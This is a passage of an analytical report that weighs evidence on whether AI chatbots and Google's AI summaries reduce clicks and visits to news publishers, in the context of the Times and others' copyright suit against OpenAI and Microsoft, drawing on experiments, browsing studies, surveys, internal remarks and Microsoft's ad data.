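All of Microsoft's newspaper figures are above 80%, about twice the effect in the Google experiment. The table sets them beside the closest comparisons.

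| Comparison | What was counted | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Google with overviews and with them hidden, searches that trigger one | Clicks per search, all outside sites | About 40% lower |
| The same, all searches | Clicks per search, all outside sites | 19% lower |
| AI Mode and Google with overviews hidden | Clicks per search or conversation, all outside sites | 44% lower |
| Bing Chat and Bing search | Clicks per link shown, three news publishers | 51% to 94% lower |

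The most obvious reason is the layout. An overview sits above a list of links, and the great majority of clicks on such pages go to that list. A chat answer replaces the list, leaving only the links it cites.

As a rough estimate, if 8% of clicks on pages with an overview go to the overview's citations, they get 0.03 clicks per search, 95% fewer than the 0.61 on a page without an overview. If the 8% instead refers to all clicks from Google, including those on pages without an overview, the citations get about 0.1 clicks per search, which is 84% fewer. Both results are close to Microsoft's newspaper figures. So counting only clicks on cited links could produce a gap of that size, even if Copilot's answers are no better than Google's at satisfying readers.

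The calculation assumes that people wouldn't click the citations more often if the list of results disappeared, but the AI Mode data suggests that they would. People in the AI Mode group made 0.36 clicks per search, 44% fewer than people who saw ordinary results with no overview. Of these experiments, this is the closest to a test of a chat assistant. Participants had to use AI Mode for every search, including searches for a particular website, which removes much of the difference in queries that complicates Microsoft's comparison. If a chat format reduces clicks by closer to 44% than 90%, much of Microsoft's gap probably reflects what people chose to ask Bing Chat, or how Microsoft counted links.

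Agarwal and Sen treat the 44% result as exploratory because many people in the AI Mode group uninstalled the extension or found a way around it, and those who stayed may click more or less than those who left. They counted a whole conversation as one search, even if it contained several questions, so there were fewer than 0.36 clicks per question.

The figures also use different units, and Microsoft's cover only three news companies. A newspaper may lose more clicks to a summary than a shop or a government form does. The Google experiment took place in early 2026, and it is unknown how far apart in time it was from Microsoft's measurements.

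AI answers probably account for part of Microsoft's gap, because hiding them from randomly chosen people raised clicks in the experiments. The size of that part is unknown for Copilot, because no public experiment has randomly given people Copilot, or withheld it, and counted their visits to publishers' sites. The earlier study of search tasks with Bing and Copilot examined how people worked. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) examined trust in AI search results and called for more causal research on publishers' traffic.

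Forcing chat on people who don't want it drives them away, as the dropouts from AI Mode show. A better test would withhold Copilot from a random sample of its existing users for a few weeks and count all their visits to news sites, which would measure the net effect on publishers. Microsoft could do this with far more people than any university researcher could. Agarwal assumes that Google has already run this kind of test, telling Seufert that it "must have done that internally".

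## Traffic, browsing and revenue records

Without a randomized test of Copilot, both sides in the case rely on observational data. OpenAI cites a study of individual users that found no loss of visits to the publishers' sites, while the publishers cite counts of how seldom chatbot users go on to any other site.

### OpenAI's study of individual users

OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) describes a study by the economist Avi Goldfarb in only a few lines. Goldfarb estimated how adopting ChatGPT affected people's visits to the plaintiffs' websites and found no impact. There was too little data on individuals for the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept, so he looked at overall traffic to those sites and again found no impact.

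The memorandum doesn't give the source of the data, the dates, the number of users or the margin of error. Such studies usually compare new users with people who start later, as Shi and colleagues did. This removes fixed differences, such as one person always reading more news than another, but not changes that coincide with starting to use the chatbot. Someone who gets a new job may start using ChatGPT and reading more news in the same month, and the extra reading would hide any visits lost to the chatbot. Overall traffic is even weaker evidence because it mixes people who use ChatGPT with people who don't.

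The result could mean different things depending on when the data were collected. OpenAI didn't open ChatGPT's search feature to people without accounts until February 2025, so earlier data would mostly cover a chatbot that answered from its training and had little information about the day's news. Later data have a different problem, because the Times restricted ChatGPT's access to its site. It blocked OpenAI's browsing agent almost a year after OpenAI announced the agent, and in April 2024 it set its servers to refuse the agent's requests. After that, ChatGPT could still use Bing's snippets but couldn't fetch articles from the Times's site, which presumably made it a poorer substitute for the newspaper.

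OpenAI mentions that the publishers' experts criticize Goldfarb's analysis but doesn't describe their criticisms, and the publishers' full response to the motions is under seal. OpenAI replies that the experts offer no empirical analysis of their own to show that ChatGPT reduced traffic. That is a fair complaint, since the publishers allege lost visits and hold the visitor records for their own sites. But even without a rival study, Goldfarb's "no impact" can mean either that the effect was close to zero or that the data couldn't show whether there was one.

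### How large an effect such a study could miss

A similar public study shows how uncertain these estimates can be. In *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025) tracked the desktop browsing of 2,041 households that started using a chatbot between December 2022 and December 2023. They found no effect on email, shopping and news sites, and used activity on those sites as a baseline for how much each household was online.

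Before taking up a chatbot, the households averaged 649 requests a week to such sites. From the 20th week afterwards, the estimated change was a fall of 778 requests, with a standard error of 825. The 95% confidence interval runs from a complete loss of these requests to more than a doubling. News sites accounted for only about a tenth of the requests, and in a typical week a household visited no news site. Goldfarb may have had much more data, but he was looking for an effect on individual publishers, which is harder to detect than an effect on news, email and shopping together. Almost none of the chatbots of 2023 could retrieve current news, so even a precise result from that year wouldn't establish the effect of today's products.

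The results for searching are firmer. About 20 weeks after starting to use a chatbot, people were making over 20% fewer conventional searches, although they searched for websites by name as often as before. Traffic to the 500 most visited sites held up. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, an article about the research, reports a 41.8% fall in traffic to the millions of mostly small sites that make up the bottom quarter of web traffic. The Times is one of the large sites, but some of the regional newspapers and Ziff Davis properties may not be.

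Other researchers found that people browsed more after they took up chatbots. Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, found that people then visited more different websites. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that total browsing increased between 2022 and 2024, mainly on leisure sites. Neither result is specific to news, and someone can visit more websites while visiting each newspaper less.

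### How visits can hold up when click-through rates are low

Goldfarb counted all visits by ChatGPT users, while Microsoft counted clicks per link shown in Bing Chat. Both results can be right, partly because most visits to a newspaper don't begin with a search.

According to UCLA Anderson Review, unpaid search results supplied 36.5% of the Times's traffic in April 2025. Suppose that readers who take up a chatbot make 21.7% fewer searches, the figure the article gives from research by Padilla and colleagues. Suppose also that the lost searches were as likely as any others to lead to the Times, and that the chatbot never sends anyone there. These readers' visits to the Times would fall by about 8% (36.5% × 21.7%). If a third of the newspaper's readers use a chatbot, its total visits would fall by less than 3%. If searches instead fell by 39%, as Shi and colleagues found, the two declines would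 be about 14% and just under 5%.

These estimated losses are probably too high for the Times, because many of its search visits must come from people typing its name, and those searches didn't decline. If they account for half of its search visits, the estimated loss falls from 8% to 4%. A study could easily fail to distinguish a 4% loss from zero, but it would matter to a business that sells advertising.

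Chatbots also account for a small part of what people do online. Gholami and colleagues tracked 308 paid volunteers starting in May 2025. Even the volunteers who used chatbots did so in only about 8% of their browsing sessions, usually alongside a search engine.

Total visits may be a poor measure of some of the harm the publishers allege. OpenAI points out that more than 95% of the Times articles in the suit predate November 2015 and says this makes the lack of impact unsurprising. But if few people visit a newspaper's site for articles that old, the newspaper could lose most of those readers without a visible change in total visits.

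No public study like Goldfarb's exists for Copilot. In its motion, Microsoft relies on its own experts on economic and consumer questions, Catherine Tucker and On Amir, but PPC Land doesn't describe their findings.

### People who visit no outside site

According to Rijo, the publishers' brief states that 87.78% of ChatGPT users visit no outside website during a search, compared with 26.91% for Google. He doesn't give the source of the numbers or the period they cover.

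The wording leaves it unclear whether these are shares of users or of searches, which can be very different. Shi and colleagues calculated both shares from their US browsing records.

| Measure | ChatGPT | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers' brief: users who visit no outside site "during a search" | 87.78% | 26.91% |
| Shi and colleagues: households with no recorded referral in ten months | 74.4% | 9.6% |
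| Shi and colleagues: ChatGPT sessions or Google queries with no recorded referral | 94.6% | 68.9% |

The 26.91% figure for Google looks much too low to be a share of searches. The table gives 68.9%, and UCLA Anderson Review cites an analysis by the research firm SparkToro in which as many as 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to an outside site. The brief's figures are more likely shares of users, counted over a period shorter than ten months.

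If so, they exaggerate the difference between the products, because people use Google so much more often. Over the ten months, the average household in the study had about 7 ChatGPT sessions and 211 Google queries. If people clicked through 5% of the time in both, the chance of never clicking would be about 70% in 7 tries and practically zero in 211. Counting users who clicked would therefore make two products with identical click rates look very different. Comparing single occasions, as in the last row of the table, avoids this problem, and the gap is still large.

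The rate for ChatGPT also changed quickly, with a monthly low of about 2.6% of sessions and a peak near 6.7%. The date of the brief's figure therefore matters as much as the date of Microsoft's.

### Clicks on Google pages with an AI summary

Pew Research Center, a US polling and research organization, tracked almost 70,000 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. According to UCLA Anderson Review, people clicked an ordinary result on 8% of the searches that produced an AI summary, 47% below the 15% rate for searches that didn't. They also stopped browsing altogether after 26% of searches with a summary, compared with 16% of those without. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* gives the same 8% and 15%, so it may draw on the same data and shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

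Pew compared different searches, but in the randomized Google experiment the kind of query explained only a small part of a similar gap.

Individual publishers have reported much larger drops. DMG Media, which publishes the Daily Mail, told Britain's competition regulator in 2025 that AI Overviews had reduced its click-through rate by up to 89%. Like Microsoft's 94%, that figure is the top of a range, and DMG Media had an interest in tighter rules for Google.

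Click-through rates have also fallen for searches that show no AI summary. The marketing agency Seer Interactive found that they dropped 41% in a year, according to UCLA Anderson Review, and the cause is unclear. A publisher that only compared its rates before and after AI Overviews arrived would attribute that drop to the overviews too.

### News traffic since 2024

News sites have lost a lot of traffic, but the totals don't show the cause. *Axios says AI is breaking the link economy* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) cites estimates from the analytics company Similarweb that US visits to about 100 leading news sites fell from a peak of about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026, a 30% decline.

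These figures are probably averages per site, although the article presents them as totals. Zhao and Berman (2025) also used Similarweb data in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, and the 30 newspaper sites in their sample averaged 5.7 million worldwide visits a day per site. The percentage decline is the same either way, but it starts from a news peak around the November 2024 US presidential election, and the end of that peak accounts for some of the 30%.

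Chatbots have replaced very little of the lost traffic. A chart in *Link economy breaks* (Fischer, 2026) shows chatbot referrals to leading US news sites growing from almost nothing in 2023 to just over 150,000 a month in 2026. Conventional search sends these sites more than 10 million a month, so chatbot referrals are about 1.5% of search referrals.

That percentage is low even relative to how much people search with chatbots. Shi and colleagues note that in November 2026, OpenAI put ChatGPT's search volume at a fifth of Google's, counting only requests that trigger a web search. If the same ratio holds in the United States, chatbots send news sites roughly 90% fewer visitors per search than search engines do, which is close to the gap for newspapers in Microsoft's data. The match may be a coincidence, because OpenAI's figure covers only one chatbot, the source of its number for Google is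 unclear, and people seem less likely to use ChatGPT than Google while reading news.

Direct visits, in which people open a site without following a link, have fallen by 25%, according to Fischer. Some of those readers may now ask a chatbot instead of opening a newspaper's home page, and click-through rates would not include those lost visits. But direct visits would also fall if people had lost interest in the news. Publishers have responded partly by buying traffic, and paid search traffic has grown 160% since 2023. A site's total traffic can therefore hold steady while the site is worse off, because it pays for more of its visits.

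The timing of the losses suggests that Google contributed more than ChatGPT. Among the newspapers that Zhao and Berman studied, direct visits declined modestly before May 2024, while visits from search held steady. After Google introduced AI Overviews that month, both declined. However, Google also updated its ranking system in August 2024, which alone could have changed search traffic. Some publishers' losses began earlier. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and AI Overviews launched about two years into that period.

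Search supplied almost 44% of the Times's traffic in 2022 and 36.5% in April 2025. If visits from other sources stayed the same, search visits fell by about 27%. If visits from other sources grew, search visits fell by less, or may not have fallen at all.

In September 2025, OpenAI asked for records that would show how Google's AI Overviews affected the Times's traffic. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2025), in *OpenAI denied US discovery over Google impact on New York Times' traffic*, reported that the magistrate judge refused to extend the discovery period to include the launch of AI Overviews. The ruling made it harder for OpenAI to show that Google, rather than ChatGPT, was responsible for any decline in traffic.

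One result suggests that AI products bring publishers readers. About three quarters of the newspapers in Zhao and Berman's sample blocked AI companies' crawlers, most of them from mid-2023. In the six weeks after a site blocked them, its visits fell by about 7% compared with sites that hadn't yet done so or never did. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 14% in the Similarweb data, and after about 20 weeks the researchers could no longer distinguish the effect from zero.

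Zhao and Berman think that chatbots mentioned the blocked newspapers less often, so fewer people thought to visit them. This explanation is hard to believe for 2023, when most chatbots answered from fixed training data. Blocking a crawler would therefore have changed little in their replies within six weeks. The finding might be more convincing if it held for 2025 or 2026, when chatbots routinely searched the web.

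### Pages crawled for each visitor sent

The publishers' brief also cites Cloudflare's crawl-to-referral ratio, which is the number of pages a company's crawlers fetch for each visitor it sends back. Cloudflare handles web traffic for many sites and sells tools for controlling crawlers. Citing Cloudflare's chief executive, the brief puts Google's ratio at 2 to 1 in 2015 and 18 to 1 in June 2025, and OpenAI's at 1,500 to 1 that month.

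The ratio compares how many pages AI companies take from websites with how many visitors they send back. Many publishers find that exchange unfair, but the ratio doesn't measure lost clicks. Suppose a crawler fetches 15,000 pages from a site in a month and the AI product sends 10 visitors, a ratio of 1,500 to 1. If the company halves its crawling, the ratio drops to 750 to 1, but the publisher still gets 10 visitors. Those 10 might never have found the site otherwise, or they might be all that remains of 200 who used to come from search. The ratio is the same in both cases because it doesn't include an estimate of how many people would have visited without the AI product.

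Companies also crawl for reasons that have little to do with answering questions. OpenAI uses one crawler to collect training data and others for search and browsing. The training crawler could copy thousands of pages in a single visit, none of which a user had asked about. Google's rise from 2 to 18 could in principle come entirely from a ninefold increase in crawling.

The number of visitors may be too low as well, because some visits arrive without a referrer.

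The published ratios vary widely. One of Cloudflare's own figures for OpenAI in mid-2025 was 1,091 to 1, more than a quarter below the chief executive's 1,500 to 1. According to PPC Land, a dashboard that Cloudflare opened in July 2026 showed ratios ranging from 118 to 1 up to nearly 50,000 to 1. Differences that large probably reflect how much each company crawls more than how its users behave.

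### Subscribers, advertising and a write-down

OpenAI also points to the publishers' finances as evidence that ChatGPT hasn't hurt them. The Times passed its goal of 12 million subscribers in 2025, and OpenAI says it is on pace for 15 million by the end of 2027. PPC Land reports that the newspaper's digital advertising revenue was $114.0 million in the second quarter of 2026, up 20.7% from a year earlier.

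Ziff Davis's revenue grew 3.5% in 2025, and it didn't name generative AI as a material risk in its annual report for that year. But on August 6, 2026, it recorded a $54.8 million goodwill impairment on its health media business as advertising revenue fell. Goodwill is the amount paid for an acquired business above the value of its identifiable assets, and a company writes it down when it expects the business to earn less than it had assumed. The charge reflects a lower estimate of the unit's future value, not cash that Ziff Davis lost that quarter.

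Less information is public about the other plaintiffs. OpenAI's memorandum discusses the Daily News group's digital subscriptions, The Intercept's member contributions and the Center for Investigative Reporting's finances after its 2024 merger, but the important details are redacted.

Revenue figures can't be used to isolate the effect of AI, because nobody knows what these companies would have earned without it. The Times might have gained subscribers even faster. Its revenue can also rise while its audience shrinks. If visits fell by 10% and advertising revenue rose by 20.7%, the newspaper would be earning 34% more advertising revenue per visit, perhaps from higher prices or more ads on each page. Subscription revenue reacts slowly because most of it comes from people who signed up earlier, so a shortage of new readers today may not show for years. AI also adds to the Times's revenue, since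 the newspaper licenses its work to an AI company. Growth at Ziff Davis is hard to interpret because the company bought CNET during 2024, so its revenue includes CNET for all of 2025 but only part of 2024.

Two studies give some reason to expect AI to hurt Ziff Davis more than the Times. Padilla and colleagues found that people saw significantly fewer display ads after they started using a chatbot. Shi and colleagues found that ad-funded sites' share of ChatGPT's referrals is 27.5 percentage points smaller than their share of Google's, while subscription sites' share is larger. A health site that explains symptoms to people arriving from search, and earns money from the ads they see, is exposed to both effects.

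But smaller budgets at drug companies or a change in Google's rankings could also have caused the write-down. Comparing search traffic across Ziff Davis's pages would be more informative than its accounts. If AI answers are responsible, pages that answer simple health questions should have lost a larger share of their search visits than laptop tests and game reviews.

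## What users said and what company staff wrote

Traffic records show which sites people visited, but not what they would have done without a chatbot. The publishers' brief cites two surveys that asked users about this. It also quotes OpenAI and Microsoft staff who thought chatbots would replace visits to news sites.

### Copilot users and web search

A Microsoft survey found that 37.2% of Copilot respondents would otherwise have used conventional web search, according to Rijo. The earlier illustration of a publisher's net loss of clicks uses this figure. Rijo doesn't report the survey's date, the number of respondents, how Microsoft chose them or what it asked. The sample could have been small, since 16 people out of 43 would give 37.2%. With 500 randomly chosen respondents, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way.

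The wording of the question probably matters more than the sample size, because people use Copilot for many things besides looking up facts. Someone who mostly uses it to draft emails could truthfully answer that they wouldn't otherwise have searched the web, even if every news question they asked Copilot replaced a search. The share of news questions that replace a search, which is what matters to a newspaper, could therefore be well above 37.2%.

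The effect on publishers also depends on what the other 62.8% would have done. If they would have asked a different chatbot, Copilot added little to publishers' losses. If some would have gone straight to a newspaper's site, the loss could be large. In the earlier example, the 372 searches that 1,000 chat queries replaced would have brought a newspaper about 19 visits. If just 20 of the remaining 628 queries replaced a direct visit, the newspaper could lose about twice as many.

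All of this assumes that people know what they would have done without Copilot, and they may not. In the randomized Google experiment, hardly any participants reported noticing a change, even though hiding AI Overviews made people click far more often. People who don't notice a change that large on their own screens are unlikely to estimate well how they would behave without Copilot. A search engine is also the obvious answer to the question of what they would have used instead, which could push the figure up.

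As with the click data, Microsoft had no reason to want a high number in court, but a high number would have been good news inside the company, which was trying to win searches from Google.

### Times subscribers who use ChatGPT for news

In the other survey, 36% of Times subscribers who use ChatGPT for news said that because of it they no longer need news from the Times at all. Rijo doesn't say who ran the survey, how many people answered or how the question was worded. The sponsor matters because parties to a lawsuit often hire experts to run surveys for the case, and small choices of wording can change the result.

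The 36% covers only subscribers who use ChatGPT for news. If a tenth of the Times's 12 million subscribers do, it represents about 430,000 people, or 3.6% of all subscribers. If three tenths do, it represents almost 11%. Rijo doesn't report the actual share, so the 36% can't be used to estimate lost readers.

It is also odd that these people were still paying for a newspaper whose news they said they didn't need. Some may have kept the subscription for the puzzles and recipes, and some may have been about to cancel. Others may have agreed with a strong statement only because the survey presented it, a common problem with agree-or-disagree questions. But a survey of current subscribers misses anyone who had already canceled because of ChatGPT, so it could understate the effect.

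The Times could check the answers against what subscribers read, which it can record when they are logged in. If the 36% had stopped needing its news, their reading should have dropped relative to that of similar subscribers after they started using ChatGPT for news and the others didn't.

The survey and Goldfarb's finding that adopting ChatGPT had no impact on visits to the plaintiffs' sites could both be right, because Goldfarb looked at everyone who adopted ChatGPT, not just those who used it for news. Suppose that a tenth of the Times readers in his data used it for news, and that 36% of them stopped visiting the newspaper's site. If they had visited as often as other readers, total visits would fall by 3.6%, which a study of this kind could easily miss. If most of the readers used ChatGPT for news, the fall would be much larger, and it would be hard to believe both results.

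### What OpenAI staff wrote

The brief also quotes employees and executives. The dates in the table come from Parekh, who quotes The New York Times for several of them, and from Bruell's (2026) Wall Street Journal report, *Tech Companies’ Staff Knew Their AI Tools Posed ‘Existential Threat’ to Publishers*.

| Speaker | Date | Remark |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI engineer | February 2023 | Users "won't click" links, however prominent |
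| Nick Turley, head of ChatGPT at OpenAI | June 2023 | AI is an "existential threat" to publishers |
| Brent Hecht, director of applied science at Microsoft | 2023 | Millions of people will soon regard AI models' use of their work as theft |
| Hecht | Soon after the Times sued in December 2023 | Microsoft's AI content strategy has started a "doom loop" |
| Turley | February 2024 | OpenAI's products are "largely substitutive, period" |
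| Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft | Not reported | Chatbots give people information they previously had to get from the source |

Turley made the two remarks eight months apart, but Katz and Abu-Fadel each combine them in one sentence, which reads as though he had said that products already replacing journalism were threatening publishers' existence. His June 2023 remark about an "existential threat" was largely a forecast, because few chatbots could fetch the day's news then. In his February 2024 message, he described the products as they were at the time and added that they "will get more and more substitutive as they get better".

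The later message is more damaging for OpenAI. Turley ran the product and presumably saw data on how people used it. The Times had also sued about two months before, so he had reason to expect that lawyers might read what he wrote. But the quotations are short and don't make clear whether he thought ChatGPT was a substitute for newspaper articles, Google searches or both. If he meant only searches, publishers would still lose some visits, but he wouldn't have been saying that ChatGPT replaces newspaper articles.

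The engineer's full remark was "no matter how prominently we show the links, users won't click." ChatGPT was about three months old at the time and didn't yet search the web, so the engineer must have been making a prediction rather than describing its click data. The prediction was roughly right. In the browsing records described earlier, only about one ChatGPT session in twenty led to an outside site.

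There was concern at OpenAI about substitution before ChatGPT existed. Parekh quotes a 2020 memo to Sam Altman and Greg Brockman from Jack Clark, then the company's policy director and later a co-founder of its rival Anthropic. Clark expected OpenAI's systems to "substitute for the labor of the people that define the culture of society". He was writing about people's work, which AI could replace even if readers clicked on links as often as before.

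In another widely quoted exchange, a staff member told Brockman, OpenAI's president, about "a hack to get around nytimes paywall", and Brockman replied "ah nice". This has even less to do with clicks, because it is evidence about how OpenAI obtained articles rather than what readers did.

### Brent Hecht and the "doom loop"

Hecht's most famous line is often misquoted. He predicted that millions of people "will soon consider" AI models' use of all their work "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions", according to Koebler (2026), *‘Doom Loop’*, on the technology news site 404 Media. Katz and the summary of Law360's *'Astonishing Theft'* present this as Hecht's own description of the copying. Constantin (2026), *'The largest theft of labor in human history'*, also reports the line as a prediction, but adds that in a second document Hecht himself called the copying perhaps the "largest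 theft of labor in human history".

Reporters also disagree about what Hecht, a scientist giving his opinion on a legal question, thought would make a "complete mockery" of fair use. According to Rijo and Parekh, he meant a court victory for the AI companies. *Unsealed documents show Microsoft, OpenAI executives all too aware of ethical concerns* (Moren, 2026) quotes an Ars Technica report saying he meant the plan to scrape news on a large scale.

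The "doom loop" document is more relevant to clicks. It argues that AI answers draw on publishers' work while taking away the visits that pay for it. Publishers then produce less, and both the web and the AI models that depend on it get worse. Bruell quotes the document as saying it's "highly unusual that an end-product threatens the economic foundations of its essential suppliers". The argument depends on publishers losing substantial income, which the quoted passages assert without giving a figure.

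Constantin presents Microsoft's click data as the figures behind the doom loop, but takes the data from the publishers' brief, not from Hecht's document. Hecht's warning was an informed judgment about Microsoft's own product if he had seen the click data when he wrote the document; otherwise, it was closer to an economic argument that anyone outside the company could have made.

Rijo and Constantin don't say who wrote the document. Constantin calls it "another Microsoft file", so a reader could easily take it for a second, independent warning. Bruell identifies the writer as Hecht. According to Parekh, Hecht also wrote that large AI models are "a product that destroys its supply chain". The theft lines, the doom loop and the supply chain remark therefore all come from one person. They show that he held the view strongly, but not that it was common at Microsoft.

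He wasn't completely alone, since the New York Times report that Parekh quotes says Microsoft employees "debated" these questions. Bruell also quotes a Microsoft researcher who told colleagues that paying content creators was "in the best interest of my employer". Anyone making that case inside a company has a reason to describe the harm vividly, because they are trying to persuade managers to spend money.

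### Nadella's testimony

According to Rijo, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified under oath that chatbots had replaced the need to go to the underlying source by giving people the information on the AI platform. He also said that anyone who wants to use paywalled material should license it.

In Abu-Fadel's weaker version, Nadella acknowledges that chatbots *can* provide information without requiring a visit to the source, which hardly anyone would dispute. Rijo's wording describes something that has already happened. The exact question Nadella was asked would help to settle which reading is fairer, because a witness may accept a lawyer's phrasing without meaning to endorse everything in it.

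Even on the stronger reading, Nadella was talking about information in general. If Copilot names an egg substitute, the user doesn't need to open a recipe site, but someone who wants to read a long investigation by the Times may still open it. The testimony doesn't show how many of the newspaper's visits are of each kind.

### How the companies replied

Microsoft says that Hecht's memos don't represent its views. According to Parekh, it told the court that Hecht is a research academic who also works at Northwestern University, that he wasn't a decision maker, and that it employed him "to present divergent and asymmetric perspectives". This reasonably answers headlines that treat his words as a company confession, but it has no bearing on whether he was right. It also doesn't help Microsoft show that it was unaware of the risk. If the company paid him to raise uncomfortable possibilities and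 he raised this one, at least some people there had heard it. Microsoft also can't claim that its chief executive wasn't a decision maker.

OpenAI's public defense focuses more on how the publishers are doing than on what its employees wrote. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, a general statement from before the unsealing, OpenAI says that the Times's business is "healthier than ever" and that the news industry's financial troubles began before ChatGPT. In court, it similarly argues that the publishers have grown since ChatGPT launched, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. Like the revenue figures, that growth doesn't rule out the substitution Turley described.

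### Knowledge of a risk and the size of an effect

Katz reports that the publishers argue the warnings show OpenAI and Microsoft knew their products would compete with journalism. The warnings are good evidence for that because most were private, they went against the employers' interests, and they came from people as senior as the head of ChatGPT. Lawyers disagree about how much this matters for fair use.

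The remarks are much weaker evidence about how many readers publishers lost, because none of those quoted includes an estimate. Turley could have called ChatGPT "largely substitutive" whether the Times had lost 2% or 30% of its visits to it, since a product can be a close substitute for an article and still have replaced few visits so far. The latest dated remark is also from February 2024, a year before ChatGPT's search feature opened to everyone. The people quoted were discussing a product quite different from the one that now answers questions about the news.

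The publishers' lawyers selected these remarks, as they did the click data. If other employees wrote that chatbots would send newspapers new readers, the defendants had access to those statements and good reason to quote them. An internal forecast of publishers' traffic with and without AI answers would be more useful than any of these remarks, whichever side produced it.

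## Microsoft's public figures on Copilot and web traffic

Microsoft's published figures on Copilot are much more favorable than those in the court brief. However, they cover ads in Copilot and visits from AI assistants, not how often people click on publishers' links, so they can be accurate without contradicting the internal data.

### The 73% claim about ads

On August 6, 2025, Microsoft's advertising business announced that ads in Copilot had a click-through rate (CTR) 73% higher than ads in traditional search. Microsoft Advertising's *73% higher CTRs* (2025) also reports a 16% higher conversion rate. A conversion is a purchase or another action the advertiser wants.

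Microsoft describes its method only in a one-line footnote. It used its own worldwide data from February to May 2025 and counted only search on sites it owns and operates. It did not give the number of ads or clicks, or either click-through rate, so the increase could be, for example, from 1% to 1.73% or from 4% to 6.9%. PPC Land gave the period as November 2024 to May 2025, but in Microsoft's footnotes those dates apply to other figures, such as the growth in voice use.

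Microsoft's figure for this advantage has varied. Microsoft Advertising's *Unlocking the power and potential of generative AI for advertisers and publishers* (2024) reported triple the CTR in chat compared with search pages for one format, multimedia ads. Microsoft Advertising's *How generative AI is reshaping search*, an interview from about a month before the 73% claim, reported "twice the click-through rates". The advantage may have shrunk, or Microsoft may have counted different ads over different months.

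To show that the clicks were valuable, Microsoft also measured how often people returned to the search results within 20 seconds of clicking an ad. They did so 19% less often with Copilot shopping ads and 59% less often with Copilot multimedia ads. But someone who clicks an ad in a chat may have no results page to return to, and Microsoft doesn't explain how it handled such cases.

### Why ads can gain clicks while publishers lose them

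Rijo reports that in the court data, publishers' links had a click-through rate 51% to 94% lower in Bing Chat than in search. One reason ads could do better is that an AI answer can replace an article but not a purchase. Someone who asks Copilot what a new tax law changes may no longer need the newspaper story, while someone who asks which running shoes suit flat feet still has to buy the shoes.

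Microsoft also gives ads a good position. According to Microsoft Advertising's *Transforming audience engagement with generative AI*, they appear below Copilot's answer, where people finish reading. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Advertising New Ad Experience, Diagnostics & Performance Snapshot* quotes Microsoft's description of "ad voice", a short passage in which Copilot explains how the ads relate to the conversation. A cited article usually gets only a link. Microsoft has a financial reason to treat ads and articles differently, since advertisers generally pay for clicks and publishers don't.

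The queries differ too. Microsoft considers the whole session, not just the last message, when it decides which conversations get an ad. A shopper who has described a budget and an injury gives Microsoft much more information than someone who types "running shoes" into Bing. Microsoft Advertising's *Transforming the future of audience engagement* reports that ad relevance metrics were 25% better in Copilot than in traditional search. Publishers' links, by contrast, also appear in answers to people who only wanted a date or a name.

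A higher CTR can still mean fewer ad clicks, because CTR is clicks divided by the number of times an ad appeared, and Microsoft says that Copilot has fewer ad placements. Suppose that 1,000 searches show 1,200 ads with a CTR of 2%, which makes 24 clicks. If 1,000 Copilot conversations show only 100 ads, a CTR 73% higher (3.46%) brings about 3.5 clicks, or 86% fewer. This example uses invented numbers because Microsoft doesn't publish how many ads it shows per conversation.

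The ad data still suggest that people will leave a chat if a link offers something the answer doesn't, so a general reluctance to leave Copilot probably doesn't explain the whole gap for newspapers. This evidence would be stronger if Microsoft had shown ads in a random sample of conversations instead of choosing suitable ones.

By April 2026, Microsoft was telling advertisers not to rely too much on click-through rate. Microsoft Advertising's *When discovery becomes decision* (2026) argues that the measure often misses how search influences people before they click. A shoe company benefits if people remember its name, but a newspaper that sells advertising on its pages earns nothing from a reader who only sees its name in an answer.

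The same post cites a marketing firm's survey in which 85% of active AI users said they check AI-generated information with a search engine. If so, some chat queries lead to a search instead of replacing one, and publishers lose fewer visits than the CTR gap suggests. But the figure doesn't measure how often people check, so it could include those who do so only once a month.

### Fast growth from a small base

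Microsoft's main public evidence on visits to publishers comes from Clarity, its tool for analyzing how people use a website. Clarity's *AI Traffic Converts at 3x the Rate of Other Channels (Study)* (2025) covers eight months of traffic to 1,277 domains, which Microsoft describes as publisher and news sites. Visits from AI assistants grew by 155.6%, far faster than visits from any other source, but still made up less than 1% of traffic.

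The table applies Microsoft's growth rates to an imaginary site that starts with a million visits a month, 0.4% of them from AI assistants.

| Source of visits | Reported growth | Visits before | Visits after | Extra visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 155.6% | 4,000 | 10,224 | 6,224 |
| Search | 24.0% | 400,000 | 496,000 | 96,000 |
| Social media | 21.5% | 100,000 | 121,500 | 21,500 |
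| Direct | 14.9% | 496,000 | 569,904 | 73,904 |

AI assistants end up with about 0.85% of the site's traffic and account for 3% of its growth. Search grows much more slowly but adds 15 times as many visits. A 1.6% fall in search visits would have canceled the whole gain from AI.

Fast growth in AI referrals is also compatible with a very low CTR. If people use an assistant three times as much and click on its links as rarely as before, it sends three times as many visitors. The study counts visits but not how often links appeared, so it can't be used to calculate a CTR. Its growth rate combines all AI assistants, and Copilot's own rate could be quite different.

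The 24% rise in search visits is surprising, given that Similarweb's estimates show leading US news sites losing traffic starting in late 2024. Clarity's sample may contain many smaller or more specialized sites. Some of the growth may also have come from sites adding Clarity to more of their pages, which would raise recorded visits from all four sources at once. Microsoft doesn't say how it dealt with this.

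### Whether better visits make up for fewer clicks

Clarity also used one month of data to compare what visitors did after they arrived. The subscription rate was 1.34% for visits from AI assistants and 0.55% for visits from search. Microsoft labels this rate "Subscription CTR" (click-through rate), so it may count clicks on a subscribe button, not completed subscriptions.

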